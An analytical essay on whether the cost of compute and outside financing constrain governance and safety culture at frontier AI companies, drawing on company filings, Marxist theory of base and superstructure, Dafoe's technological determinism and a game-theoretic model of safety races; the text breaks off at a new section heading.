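# Whether technology and money limit governance and safety culture in AI companies

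## How frontier AI is built and paid for, and what it would mean for that to limit governance

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, lists five companies as leaders in computing power as of late 2025: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Anthropic and SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok. Frontier developers have tried several ways to restrain themselves. Some put a non-profit in control or wrote a public purpose into the company charter, and many have published policies on when they would withhold a dangerous model. Most of these arrangements have since changed, over the same years that models became far more capable and expensive.

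The need for chips, and for the money to buy them, may leave AI companies little room to govern themselves as they like, or their governance may reflect choices that founders, investors and lawmakers could have made differently. Judging between these explanations requires knowing what developers spend their money on and what it would mean for technology or money to "limit" governance or safety culture.

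### How a developer makes a model and uses it

A current AI model is a program with adjustable values, often hundreds of billions of them. Training means adjusting those values to improve the model's output. It takes compute, the industry's word for the computing power of specialised chips in data centres.

AI developers use most of their research compute for work that customers never see. Staff train small models to find out which methods work, generate artificial text for later training, and build models that the company never releases. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, and that only 9.6% of it went into the final training runs of released models. The same calculation was possible for two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, because both had published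 their accounts before listing on the stock exchange. It gave 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai. The estimates have wide error bars because they depend on assumptions about the rental price of chips and the rate at which the chips do useful work. Still, a safety rule that applies only to the final run would not cover most of a developer's research compute.

The final run begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of documents. In post-training, staff train the model on worked examples, then set it tasks and let the training program strengthen whatever led to a good result. The model has to make a great many attempts at these tasks, and each one uses chip time. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, earlier gains came largely from making models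 bigger, while recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute when the model is used.

Next, staff and sometimes outsiders test whether the model could help a novice make a weapon or break into a computer network, and whether it behaves as its makers intended. Testing uses compute, though the published cost breakdowns don't list it separately. It also takes calendar time, which may matter more to a company in a race.

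After release, the company runs the model to answer customers' requests, which engineers call inference. Each answer takes chip time, and models that work through many intermediate steps before answering need more. The company also uses the model itself, often before the public has it, to write code, run experiments and prepare data for the next model. A rule that applies only at public release does not cover this internal use.

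All of these activities draw on the same chips. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, at most 27% of Anthropic's compute bill in the first half of 2026 went on serving paying customers, and at least 66% went on training, research and internal use. Safety research is somewhere within that larger share. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, quotes Anthropic's description of its compute as "a single, fungible pool" and builds an economic model in which a chip used for safety research is unavailable for serving customers or advancing the frontier. The model starts from an assumed, not measured, split of 50% for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers.

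### Who pays

In a breakdown of February 2026, Epoch AI sorted the operating costs of three developers by type. As percentages they come out as follows.

| Developer and period | Compute for research and training | Compute for serving customers | Staff and everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | 42% | 28% | 30% |
| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | 45% | 12% | 43% |
| Z.ai, January to June 2025 | 59% | 3% | 38% |

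Compute therefore made up 70% of costs at Anthropic, 57% at MiniMax and about 62% at Z.ai. The figures for MiniMax and Z.ai come from their listing documents. The Anthropic figure is based on press reports, and Epoch AI calls it somewhat speculative. According to filing figures in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*, Anthropic's share had fallen to about 53% by the first half of 2026, as partner fees and marketing grew faster than compute costs.

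All three companies spent more than they earned. Anthropic spent a little over twice its revenue, MiniMax about six times, and Z.ai more than eleven times. Somebody else has to cover the difference and can ask for something in return. This is the clearest way the price of chips could affect how a company is governed.

Much of the money passes through the large cloud companies, which buy the chips, build the data centres and rent them out. Epoch AI estimates in *The finances of AI* that a data centre drawing one gigawatt of power costs about $38 billion up front. The latest plans of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft add up to $720–740 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). In the third quarter, the four spent more than $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier. Not all of this spending is for AI, and Google and Meta use part of theirs for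 their own models. The four companies can no longer fund the building from internal cash, according to Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026), and Alphabet, Google's parent, plans to raise $85 billion by issuing shares.

Ownership of the chips has also become more concentrated. Epoch AI calculates that the same four companies and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. A developer without its own data centres may depend on one firm in several ways. Hindustan Times points out that Amazon and Google each invest in Anthropic, sell it compute, resell its models and compete with it.

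Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) uses Anthropic as a test case and finds that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to further growth. If so, a developer with a good model can raise the capital it needs. What it has to accept in exchange matters more for governance than whether it can raise the money.

### Rules on paper, and habits

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) describes governing as setting rules for the use of systems and resources, enforcing them, settling disputes about them and holding rule-breakers to account. Inside a company, much of this depends on who can appoint, overrule or stop whom. Four governance devices recur among frontier developers.

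A non-profit has no owners and is not allowed to distribute profits. It controls a company when it can appoint and remove the company's directors. OpenAI's commercial arm began under this arrangement. The people with final authority then don't have to answer to shareholders, although the company may still need shareholders' money.

A **public benefit corporation** is a for-profit company whose directors must by law consider other interests besides the shareholders' return. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed before offering shares to the public, lists what its directors have to balance: the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a stated public purpose. Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, lets only stockholders with a minimum holding sue over that balance, so affected people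 who hold no stock cannot enforce it.

**Founder voting shares** give founders more votes than their financial stake would. Under Anthropic's planned listing, a company organised by the seven co-founders will hold a single share with 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters and no claim on profits. An independent trust separately elects the majority of the board. Such a share helps founders resist pressure from investors, but it protects a safety policy only as long as the founders support it.

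A developer's **safety framework** is a published policy that links a model's dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. For example, if tests suggest that the model could help someone make a biological weapon, the company has to add protections before it goes further. Twelve companies published or updated a framework in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. These commitments are still largely voluntary, and a company can usually rewrite its own framework.

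No such document settles what an engineer does with an odd test result on the evening before a launch. That depends on safety culture, the shared habits and priorities that shape how staff treat risk when no rule forces them. The term comes from nuclear power. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, a panel that advised the International Atomic Energy Agency, used it in its report on the 1986 Chernobyl reactor accident. In 1991 the group devoted a whole report to the idea, defining safety culture as the attitudes and characteristics of organisations and individuals that give safety the attention it deserves, ahead of other aims.

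A year later the group revised its account of Chernobyl, which had first focused on the operators, and put more weight on faults in the reactor's design. It also found that safety culture was weak among designers and regulators as well as in the control room. So even in the accident that made the term famous, experts had trouble separating what people did from what the reactor's design made likely.

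### Three strengths of constraint

"Technology and money limit governance" can mean at least three things, and evidence for a weak version is often mistaken for evidence of a strong one. An invented company, Alder, helps to distinguish them. Alder earns $10 billion a year but needs $30 billion to stay at the frontier, nearly all of it for compute, so investors have to supply the other $20 billion. A non-profit board controls Alder and can veto any release.

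On this reading, money limits governance by ruling an arrangement out, so nobody will invest $20 billion in Alder on any terms while its board keeps the veto. The evidence would support this if Alder asked every large enough fund, offered larger and larger stakes, got nothing, and then raised the full sum within weeks of dropping the veto, and if other developers had the same experience. The claim would be refuted by one company that raised comparable money over several rounds, kept a veto its board was prepared to use, and stayed at the frontier. The last condition matters because Alder can always keep its board's veto by shrinking to what $10 billion will buy. Money would therefore rule out only the combination of the veto and a place at the frontier.

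Technology and money may limit governance by **making it costly**. Suppose investors will give Alder the $20 billion for 10% of the company if it drops the veto, but want 12.5% if the veto stays. The first offer values Alder at $200 billion, so keeping the veto would cost it another 2.5 percentage points, worth $5 billion at that valuation. Evidence for this claim would be a gap of this kind between the terms for similar companies with and without a veto, or between offers to the same company. The claim fails if investors offer the same terms either way and the veto costs Alder nothing in sales or delay. It can still be true if Alder keeps the veto, because Alder may be accepting the cost. A cost that one company can bear may put another out of business, so a veto can become impossible to keep when funds run short.

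Safety work can also delay capability progress, though the delay may be smaller than it sounds. In Gan's model, halving the share of compute for capability research slows progress to about 71% of its former pace rather than 50%, because extra compute brings diminishing returns. Near the allocation Gan examines, moving one percentage point of compute from capability research to safety research delays the end of an 18-month period of rapid progress by roughly three days. These numbers depend on assumptions that nobody has tested at this scale, but they show that the claim "safety work slows us down" is incomplete without an estimate of the delay.

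**Tilting the choice.** Circumstances can repeatedly push decisions one way even when nobody demands anything and neither option costs much more than the other. A single decision can't show whether this is happening, so suppose Alder's managers face 40 close calls in a year over whether spare chips should go to customers or to safety tests. Customers bring in revenue within the month, while the benefit of a test is hard to quantify. If chips are scarce and customers get them in 28 of the 40 cases, that suggests a tilt, because a fair coin would land heads 28 or more times in 40 tosses less than once in a hundred tries. But the managers may just prefer customers. A year when chips are plentiful would help separate the two explanations. If the count then drops to about 20, scarcity caused the tilt. If it stays at 28 with the same managers and changes only when new ones arrive, the managers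 were the cause.

Suppose that Alder gives up the veto and newspapers report that it had to. Giving up the veto is consistent with every version above. It is also consistent with Alder having faced no constraint, if the chief executive disliked the board and used investors as an excuse. To tell which explanation is right, one would want to know which offers Alder turned down, what terms its rivals got, and who first proposed the change.

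Good evidence that a constraint exists does not establish its cause. Alder needs $20 billion in outside funding because of the price and quantity of chips, but investors' dislike of the veto has more to do with company law and the returns they expect.

Karl Marx and his followers held that productive resources, and who controls them, shape law and culture. For an AI developer, this would mean that compute, investors and suppliers shape its board and its habits. Theorists of competition argue that companies that restrain themselves lose money, staff and customers to those that do not, so the unrestrained companies end up at the frontier regardless of what anyone intended. Some philosophers of technology believe that certain machines require, or at least strongly favour, a particular kind of organisation, no matter who owns them. Many historians and sociologists of technology disagree with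 all three views. They maintain that people and institutions make choices, and that an outcome that looks inevitable afterwards was one of several possible.

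## The view that economic structure shapes rules and culture

Karl Marx's *A Contribution to the Critique of Political Economy* (1859) describes how he came to economics through law. He had studied jurisprudence, and as editor of a Rhineland newspaper in 1842 and 1843 he had to deal with the provincial assembly's debates on forest thefts. He found he knew too little about what he calls material interests. His later studies convinced him that legal relations originate in the material conditions of life, so nobody can understand them in isolation or as products of the general progress of the human mind.

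### Base and superstructure

In Marx's theory, people who produce things together enter into relations of production, which are relations of control over tools, materials and labour. Examples are the relations between a lord and his serfs and between a factory owner and his hired workers. People don't choose these relations freely. The relations suit the productive forces of the time, meaning the tools, materials and skills that people have. Together they form the economic structure of society, which is the "real foundation" on which a legal and political superstructure rises.

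The theory also explains change. Relations of control that once helped productive forces grow eventually become their "fetters". A period of upheaval follows, in which law and politics change "sooner or later" along with the economic foundation. Marx warns against explaining such a period by what people at the time thought they were doing, just as one does not judge a man by his opinion of himself. Following this advice would mean giving little weight to an AI company's mission statement.

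The scheme transfers to an AI company roughly as follows.

| Level | In a society | In an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Productive forces | Tools, raw materials, labour, technical knowledge | Chips, algorithms, researchers' skill |
| Relations of control | Who has power over those forces, and who lacks it | Shares, cloud contracts, employment |
| Superstructure | Law, political institutions and, more loosely, ideas | Board, charter, safety policy, norms |

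The middle row is the base in Marx's sense, and it has to suit the productive forces in the top row. The argument about AI companies needs both rows, because chips are so expensive that the companies need outside investors. If the theory holds at this scale, a non-profit board that once helped a laboratory attract idealistic researchers becomes a fetter when the laboratory needs billions of dollars for chips, and then gives way. Safety culture should change too, because Marx holds that people's social existence also determines their forms of consciousness, which he lists separately from law and politics. An engineer who is paid in shares and whose manager counts launches might come to treat an odd test result as noise.

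Marx, however, was writing about whole societies over centuries. At that scale, a company under a non-profit, a public benefit corporation and an ordinary company are all capitalist, because each hires people for wages and buys or rents its chips on a market. His theory gives no reason to expect one charter rather than another. The claim about AI companies has the same form as his argument but needs its own evidence.

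### How much the base decides

Friedrich Engels, Marx's collaborator, came to think that their followers had oversimplified the theory, and he took part of the blame. He wrote in *Engels to J. Bloch* (1890) that he and Marx had only ever claimed that production is the "ultimately determining" element in history. He argued that constitutions, legal forms, philosophical theories and religious beliefs also affect events, and often matter more in deciding what form a struggle takes.

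Engels thought that Prussia's rise as a great power had economic causes, but that only a pedant would claim economic necessity alone explained why Brandenburg rose rather than one of the many other small states in northern Germany. Brandenburg's entanglement with Poland also mattered. Similarly, the cost of compute might make it likely that AI developers will loosen their early restraints, but which developer does so first and what replaces the old rules would depend on lawyers and personalities.

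Under this theory, economic structure "ultimately" shapes rules and culture, but "ultimately" sets no date. If a trust keeps control of a developer's board for ten years, a defender of the theory can always reply that economic pressure will prevail later. This may not matter much over centuries, but it makes the theory close to untestable for companies that are barely a decade old.

Engels also argues that each person's will conflicts with everyone else's, producing an outcome that nobody willed, although every will contributes to it. On this account, a chief executive can sincerely want to go slowly and still run a company that goes fast.

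In *Base and Superstructure in Marxist Cultural Theory* (1973), the critic Raymond Williams argues that the word "determine" has two meanings. One comes from theology and means that an outside cause fixes in advance everything that follows. The other comes from ordinary social experience and means setting limits and exerting pressure. Marxist writers on culture had often relied on the theological meaning, and Williams wanted them to give it up.

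His distinction fits the different degrees of constraint a company might face. An economic base can set limits, which rule out some arrangements, or exert pressure, which makes an arrangement harder to sustain or tilts many small decisions the same way. In the theological sense, someone who knew a developer's chips, owners and contracts could work out its charter from them. Hardly anyone defends that claim about AI companies, though critics of economic explanations often attack it.

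Williams thought the base needed even more revision than the superstructure. Marxists had come to treat it as a fixed object, when it consists of what people do, including their conflicts. He used an awkward example from Marx, in which a man who makes a piano is a productive worker but a man who plays it is not. This puts the piano maker in the base and the pianist in the superstructure, which Williams called a dead end for anyone studying culture.

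Some work at AI companies is hard to classify as either production or rule-keeping. An engineer who trains a model to write better code plainly adds to the productive forces. One who trains it to refuse dangerous requests seems to be carrying out a safety policy, but her work is also part of what the company sells, because many customers would not buy a model that ignored its instructions. Some safety work may therefore survive commercial pressure easily. The market does not protect work that no customer notices, such as a slow test for a rare danger. That work may have to depend on people's convictions, which Williams leaves room for when he writes that no mode of production exhausts human practice, energy or intention.

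### Cohen's functional explanation

The philosopher G. A. Cohen gave the theory its most exact form in *Karl Marx's Theory of History* (1978). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analytical Marxism* (2022), he found two claims in Marx that seem to conflict: the level of the productive forces explains the relations of control, yet those relations govern how the productive forces develop. The same puzzle arises for an AI company if chips and money explain why it has the board it has, because that board also decides which models to train and how many chips to buy.

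Cohen's solution is **functional explanation**, which accounts for something by what it does. His standard example is that birds have hollow bones because hollow bones help them fly. Cohen agrees that an effect can't explain its own cause, so he explains the bones by a fact that was already true of the birds' situation, which is that hollow bones would make flight easier. In a functional explanation, one thing happens because conditions were already such that it would bring about another.

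The argument about history then goes step by step:

1. Human productive power tends to grow. Cohen calls this the development thesis, and measures the growth by how much less labour it takes to meet the producers' basic needs.
2. At any given level of productive power, some relations of control would help it grow further, and others would hold it back.
3. Relations that would help come into being, and last, because they would help. Once they start to hold production back, new ones replace them.
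4. Laws and political institutions last because they steady the relations of control that production needs at the time.

Suppose that Alder, the invented developer whose non-profit board can veto any release, would attract the investment it needs for compute if it dropped the veto. If the board gives up the veto, Cohen's explanation is that it did so because, given the price of chips and investors' attitudes, dropping the veto would pay for the chips. This implies that Alder would have kept the veto if chips had been cheap, which is a stronger claim than that the money arrived afterwards.

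This view also implies that rules that cost a company nothing should last longer than expensive ones. Suppose that ten developers each have a release veto, which investors dislike, and a rule against political donations, which investors don't care about. If eight developers drop the veto within five years and only one drops the donations rule, the needs of production look like a good explanation. If six drop the veto and six drop the donations rule in that time, something else is causing companies to drop their rules, perhaps new managers who dislike any rules they inherit.

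Functional explanation also resolves the puzzle about the board, because directors can make real decisions about technology even if the needs of that technology explain why they have their powers. One case of a board delaying a model therefore does not refute the economic view. A board that repeatedly decided against growth, despite serious losses, and kept its powers while the company stayed at the frontier would count against it.

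### Elster's demand for a mechanism

Jon Elster, who founded analytical Marxism with Cohen and the economist John Roemer, argued in *Marxism, functionalism, and game theory* (1982) and in later books that such explanations fail in social science. In biology, natural selection connects the benefit of a feature to its spread, since birds that fly better leave more offspring. Elster saw no such general connection in society. He held that explaining a social fact requires showing "the nuts and bolts, the cogs and wheels", by which he meant the desires and beliefs of individuals.

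In Alder's case he would want to know who did what, and why. An investor may have refused to sign until the veto was removed. The finance chief may have removed it in advance, guessing that investors would object. Or a lawyer may have left it out of a new charter that nobody read closely, in which case the price of chips had nothing to do with it. Without this kind of detail, functional explanations are too easy to produce, since the same person could explain the veto's removal by saying that it blocked investment or its survival by saying that it reassured customers.

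According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Cohen replied that a functional explanation can be sound before anyone has found a mechanism for it, though finding one would improve it. Nineteenth-century Darwinians explained birds' hollow bones well without knowing about genetics, which later improved the explanation. The comparison is a little generous to Marxism, because Darwin already had natural selection, which is a large part of a mechanism.

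Cohen's other reply concerned game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on what others choose, which Elster wanted to use instead. Cohen agreed that it could help explain who wins a particular political struggle, but argued that whether the result lasts depends on material conditions. In a company, for example, nerve and timing may decide who wins a boardroom fight, but whether the winner's rules are still in force three years later may depend more on the cost of the next model.

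Other members of the school defended explanations that do not reduce to individuals. Erik Olin Wright, Andrew Levine and Elliott Sober pointed out that the same social outcome can come about in many ways, and gave the economic survival of firms as an example. If one developer lost its veto through an investor's ultimatum, another through a lawsuit and a third through a quiet amendment, explaining each case only by what individuals did would miss what the cases had in common. But seeing a common pattern takes a fair number of cases, and only a handful of companies work at the AI frontier, so Elster's explanations based on individuals are more useful here than they would be in a study of ten thousand firms.

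Accounts differ on how the dispute between Cohen and Elster ended. Alan Ryan wrote in *Can Marxism be rescued?*, in the London Review of Books, that Cohen had come to agree with Elster that functional explanations are indefensible. The encyclopedia, however, takes Cohen's defence of them from a book he published in 1988. Schwartz (1993) argued that Elster's demand for mechanisms supports functional explanation better than Cohen's own theory does. Schwartz's reading seems the most useful here. For AI companies, the obvious candidate for a mechanism is competition, which may push companies that keep expensive restraints off the frontier.

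### A share that is both a legal rule and a relation of control

Marx wrote that property relations are the relations of production expressed in legal terms. The philosopher H. B. Acton thought this made the theory circular, because if law defines who controls production, law is part of the economic foundation and cannot also rest on it. Philosophers call this the problem of legality.

A special share in an AI company is hard to place in the table. Suppose that Alder replaces its non-profit board with a trust that holds a single share, which pays no dividend but elects three of the five directors. The share is a relation of control, because those directors decide how Alder's chips are used, but it is also part of the superstructure, because it consists of a clause in Alder's charter. Anthropic's independent trust is a real example of this arrangement.

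In *The Violence of Abstraction*, Derek Sayer (1987) sets out Cohen's answer to Acton before criticising it. Cohen defined ownership by people's real powers over things rather than their legal rights. If someone steals a cart and hides it, the thief has power over it even though the owner still has the right to it. Because Cohen treats relations of production as powers and law as rights, it makes sense to ask whether the powers explain the rights.

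This distinction matters in practice for Alder, whose trust has the right to elect three directors. Whether the trust has the power to match depends on what happens when those directors order a training run to stop. It has that power if the engineers stop the run, but little if they threaten to leave for a rival and the directors back down within a week. Finding out who controls an AI company therefore requires asking Cohen's question as well as reading the charter.

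But his answer does not explain the law well here. The trust owns no chips, employs no engineers and lends no money. Its power comes from the charter and from courts that would enforce it, so this power cannot explain why the legal rule exists. A cloud company, by contrast, has the machines in its own buildings and could switch them off, lawfully or not.

Sayer makes the same objection with evidence from eighteenth-century England, where the historian E. P. Thompson found that law was part of production, through property rights and farming rules. Magistrates regulated hours and pay, Parliament passed acts enclosing land, and one law forbade people to shear sheep within five miles of the coast. Nobody could describe who controlled land and labour without mentioning such laws. Sayer accepts that one can define property in general without them, but argues that they were part of English property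 in particular, just as yellow is part of what makes a lemon even though one can define fruit without mentioning it.

A late note by Marx, which Sayer quotes, gives Cohen some support. In it, Marx says that traders treat one another as owners when they exchange goods, and that legal contracts come later. That may be true of barter, but it does not fit a Delaware corporation, which does not exist until the state has registered it, and whose shares did not exist as a custom before then.

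Cohen can still reply that even if law creates the trust's power, the legal rule lasts because it serves the needs of production. Alder would then keep the trust's share for as long as it helped, say by attracting researchers who would not work for an ordinary company, and would drop it once it cost more in investment than it brought in. This avoids the circle but brings back Elster's question of who would drop it. If the charter can change only with the trust's consent, the people whose power depends on the rule would have to agree to give it up. A well-drafted rule can therefore withstand economic pressure for a long time. How long depends on the drafting as well as on economic conditions such as the price of chips.

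### Dependence on cloud companies

The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the large technology companies, has studied control over chips that does not come from a company's own charter. It argues that AI companies need ever more compute, which few companies can supply on the scale required. OpenAI and Mistral therefore turned to Microsoft, and Anthropic to Google and Amazon. OpenAI got computing at a fraction of the normal cost, and in exchange Microsoft got billions of dollars in cloud commitments and a share of OpenAI's future revenue.

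By the spring of 2025, OpenAI had gained the freedom to use other suppliers. But AI Now found that Microsoft still had access to OpenAI's intellectual property and a 20% share of its revenue, and that outside developers could build on OpenAI's models only through Microsoft's cloud. These terms, which predate OpenAI's restructuring of October 2025, cover revenue, access and distribution. A supplier could enforce all of them without knowing its customer's safety policy.

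Two other terms did affect governance. Microsoft could block OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit company, or demand something in return for allowing it. OpenAI's board could trigger a clause that would cut Microsoft off from OpenAI's most advanced technology, and OpenAI officials had reportedly proposed using it. Microsoft's power to block the conversion meant that a major investor could preserve non-profit control, whereas the simplest economic account would have investors pushing to end it. Microsoft's stake explains why it had a say, but predicting how it would use that say requires knowing its interests and its managers' plans.

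AI Now also considers whether cheaper AI would reduce this dependence. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek announced a model comparable to OpenAI's latest at a fraction of the compute cost. AI Now expects the cloud companies to gain either way. If compute stays scarce, they control the supply. If models need less of it, lower prices will draw in more users, who will still run their models in the same data centres. Even CoreWeave, a newer cloud company, got almost all its business from large technology companies such as Microsoft.

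This argument is more convincing about profits than about control. A supplier can earn more from cheap compute and still lose control over any one customer, because a developer that needs fewer chips can switch suppliers more easily. How easily developers can switch matters more for the governance of AI companies than the supplier's total income.

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, extended the argument to safety culture in Interconnects' *AI Safety Culture Confronts Capitalism*, written in 2024 while senior staff were leaving OpenAI. He observed that the leading laboratories were coming to test and release models much as Google and other large companies do. His explanation was close to Marx's, in that he attributed the shift to the need to pay for the next generation of models rather than to a change in the laboratories' beliefs. To raise something like $100 billion, a laboratory had to look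 normal to traditional investors, for instance by going public, or already be a large technology company. OpenAI had promised 20% of its compute to a team working on the safety of future, more powerful systems, and Lambert thought that such a promise could not be kept as investment and competition grew.

Lambert also doubted that Anthropic or Safe Superintelligence, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, could thrive on their own, because even OpenAI, the best-known company in the field, could barely raise enough for its own goals. He thought it likely that other laboratories would end up inside larger companies. This has not happened to Anthropic. By 2026 it was preparing to sell shares to the public in its own name, which fits his point that the money comes through ordinary financial channels. But investors would not usually call Anthropic's trust and its founders' voting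 share normal, so they seem to have accepted more oddity than Lambert expected, at least from a company whose products sell.

Lambert also argues in Interconnects that a company's culture can matter more to its technology than its stated goals do, because AI systems take on the character of the people who build them and employees take after their leaders. If that is right, culture helps to shape the productive forces as well as being shaped by them. Cohen could accept this, just as he accepted that relations of control affect production, provided that economic needs explain which cultures last. Lambert's evidence does not show that they do. It shows that staff who put safety first were losing arguments at one company while it was raising money, but it does not explain why a laboratory that disliked investors' terms could not build smaller models and keep its habits.

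## The view that competition removes companies that restrain themselves

Elster found that Marxist explanations lacked a mechanism. Selection by competition, in which companies that restrain themselves lose ground to those that don't, could be that mechanism.

### Dafoe's version of technological determinism

Technological determinism is a family of claims that technology develops largely by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it. Scholars mostly use the term to dismiss arguments. Allan Dafoe, who now works at Google DeepMind, tried to make the term useful in his article *On Technological Determinism* (2015) by separating the claims it covers.

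Some of these claims are about whether technology develops independently of society, and others are about its power over society. A person can accept one kind and reject the other. An engineer might believe that some laboratory would have built large language models by about 2020 whoever was in charge, yet think that companies can govern them however they like. A historian might believe that a few funders steered research towards large models, and that those models then forced companies to reorganise. Only the historian's determinism, which is about technology's effects rather than its invention, directly concerns boards and safety policies.

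Constructivists hold that the choices and conflicts of social groups shape technologies and their effects. Dafoe argues that constructivists and determinists can both be right, mainly because they work at different scales. A researcher who spends two years with one design team sees arguments, budgets and accidents that could have gone another way. Comparing industrial countries over two centuries shows that nearly all of them built railways and electricity grids.

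Dafoe explains the large-scale pattern with **military-economic adaptationism**, the theory that military and economic rivalry limits which combinations of technology and social organisation survive. In a February 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he responded to an old argument against determinism, that technology merely opens a door, by saying that competition "forces us through". Many groups can ignore a new technology at first, but once one group uses it to gain an advantage, the others have to adopt it or lose resources to that group.

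He treats this as one case of a broader theory, sociotechnical selectionism, which also allows for constructivist explanations. Regulators and customers, as well as rivals, can favour some arrangements over others. The influence of competition therefore depends on how strong it is in a particular industry.

### One company over five years

States have competed for centuries, whereas the disputes about AI companies concern single firms over a few years. Selection that is hardly visible over a few years can have a large effect over a long period. Suppose that safety rules shrink Alder, the invented developer, by 5% a year relative to an unrestrained rival that starts at the same size. Alder would be 77% as large as the rival after five years, 36% as large after 20 years, and less than 8% as large after 50 years. To shrink Alder to a sixth of the rival's size within five years, the rules would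 have to reduce its relative size by about 30% a year.

But AI companies may go through more rounds of competition in five years than most firms do. If a new generation of models arrives every six months and Alder loses 5% each time, after five years it is 60% of its rival's size. There may also be a threshold below which a developer can't pay for the next training run and immediately leaves the frontier.

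With so few companies, luck also affects which ones stay at the frontier. Suppose that restrained developers have a 60% chance of staying there for five years and unrestrained ones have an 80% chance. If their fortunes are independent, two restrained developers would both stay there 36% of the time. Whether both stayed or one failed, the outcome would be weak evidence about whether restraint is a handicap.

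Companies can also change before competition removes any of them. A chief executive who expects to lose customers may drop a safety rule, though that expectation may be mistaken or held because it is convenient. Dafoe's mechanism can therefore explain a change within five years. But that explanation needs evidence of what the company lost by restraining itself or what its managers had good reason to fear, which the history of armies and empires can't provide.

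### A race in which caution loses

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to build the first very powerful AI, in which being careful slows a team down. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and an upper limit μ, with every value equally likely. Each team chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

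A team's payoff is 1 if it builds a successful AI and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival succeeds, its payoff is 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 the teams don't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The limit μ reflects how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When μ is large, a team can gain little by dropping its precautions.

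Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own. In the simplest version, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If two teams with μ = 1 and *e* = 1 both start at a safety level of 0.8, and one cuts its level by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by about 0.01. Each extra win is worth 0.8, so the team gains 0.008. But it would have won half the time anyway, and those wins are now slightly less safe, so it loses 0.005. The cut leaves the team better off overall, and its rival has the same reason to make one. Teams stop gaining from cuts at a safety level of 0.5, where the gain and the loss from a 0.01 cut are both 0.005.

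At that point the chance of disaster is 50%, and each team has an expected payoff of 0.25, compared with 0.5 if both had stayed at full safety. But a team that returned to full safety alone would win only one time in eight, halving its expected payoff to 0.125. The chance of disaster would fall only to about 44%, because the less careful rival would usually win.

In general, the equilibrium safety level with *n* teams is μ/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1. With five teams, each would have won only a fifth of the time anyway, so each loses less by cutting safety, and the level falls to 0.2. The table shows the chance of disaster for μ = 1, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas.

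| Teams and enmity | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Less enmity makes the race safer in every case, because a team that minds a rival's success less has less reason to take risks. More teams usually make the race more dangerous, except when teams know only their own capabilities and skill matters far more than risk-taking. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals. With μ = 6 and *e* = 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from about 2% with two teams to 0.5% with five.

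Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the race is safest when no team knows how it or its rivals are doing. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to take risks, and a leader that learns its rival is close has a reason to drop precautions.

In this model, the careful team loses because the rules make safety always reduce its score. Real customers sometimes pay for reliability, which would weaken the effect. The race also happens only once, so no team can slow down, see whether its rival follows, and speed up again if it doesn't. No team goes bankrupt either, so the model shows that restraint can put a company at a disadvantage, but not that the market removes companies that accept that disadvantage.

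### Slack

When every team knows all the teams' capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by enmity. Suppose the lead is 0.3 and enmity is 0.5, so the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6. The second team can overtake only by lowering its safety level below 0.3, so winning would be worth slightly less than 0.3 to it. Letting the leader win is worth 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.3, so the second team keeps its precautions. If the leader were any more careful, the second team would do better by cutting its precautions and overtaking. With a lead of 0.5 or more, the leader could choose complete safety without being overtaken.

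A lead over rivals gives a company slack, meaning time or resources beyond what it needs to keep its position. A developer six months ahead can spend four months on safety tests and still release first, while one that is a month ahead can't. Anthropic applies this reasoning in its revised pledge on pausing, which depends partly on whether the company has a significant lead.

High profits also give a company room to restrain itself. A safety programme costing $2 billion a year takes a tenth of a $20 billion profit, but it doubles the losses of a company already losing $2 billion. Google and Meta can pay for restraint with profits from their older businesses. A developer that loses money depends on investors, who can stop funding it after one disappointing model. Competition should therefore affect financially weak companies first and most severely.

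A lead over rivals or spare money does not by itself make a company careful. Managers can use a lead to run tests or to get further ahead, and they can spend profits on chips as easily as on safety staff. When a company drops a safeguard and blames competition, its finances and its position against rivals offer a rough check on that explanation. If it was short of money and level with its rivals, competition is a plausible cause. If it was well ahead and investors were eager to fund it, its managers probably had more choice than they admit.

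### Rivals that can respond to each other

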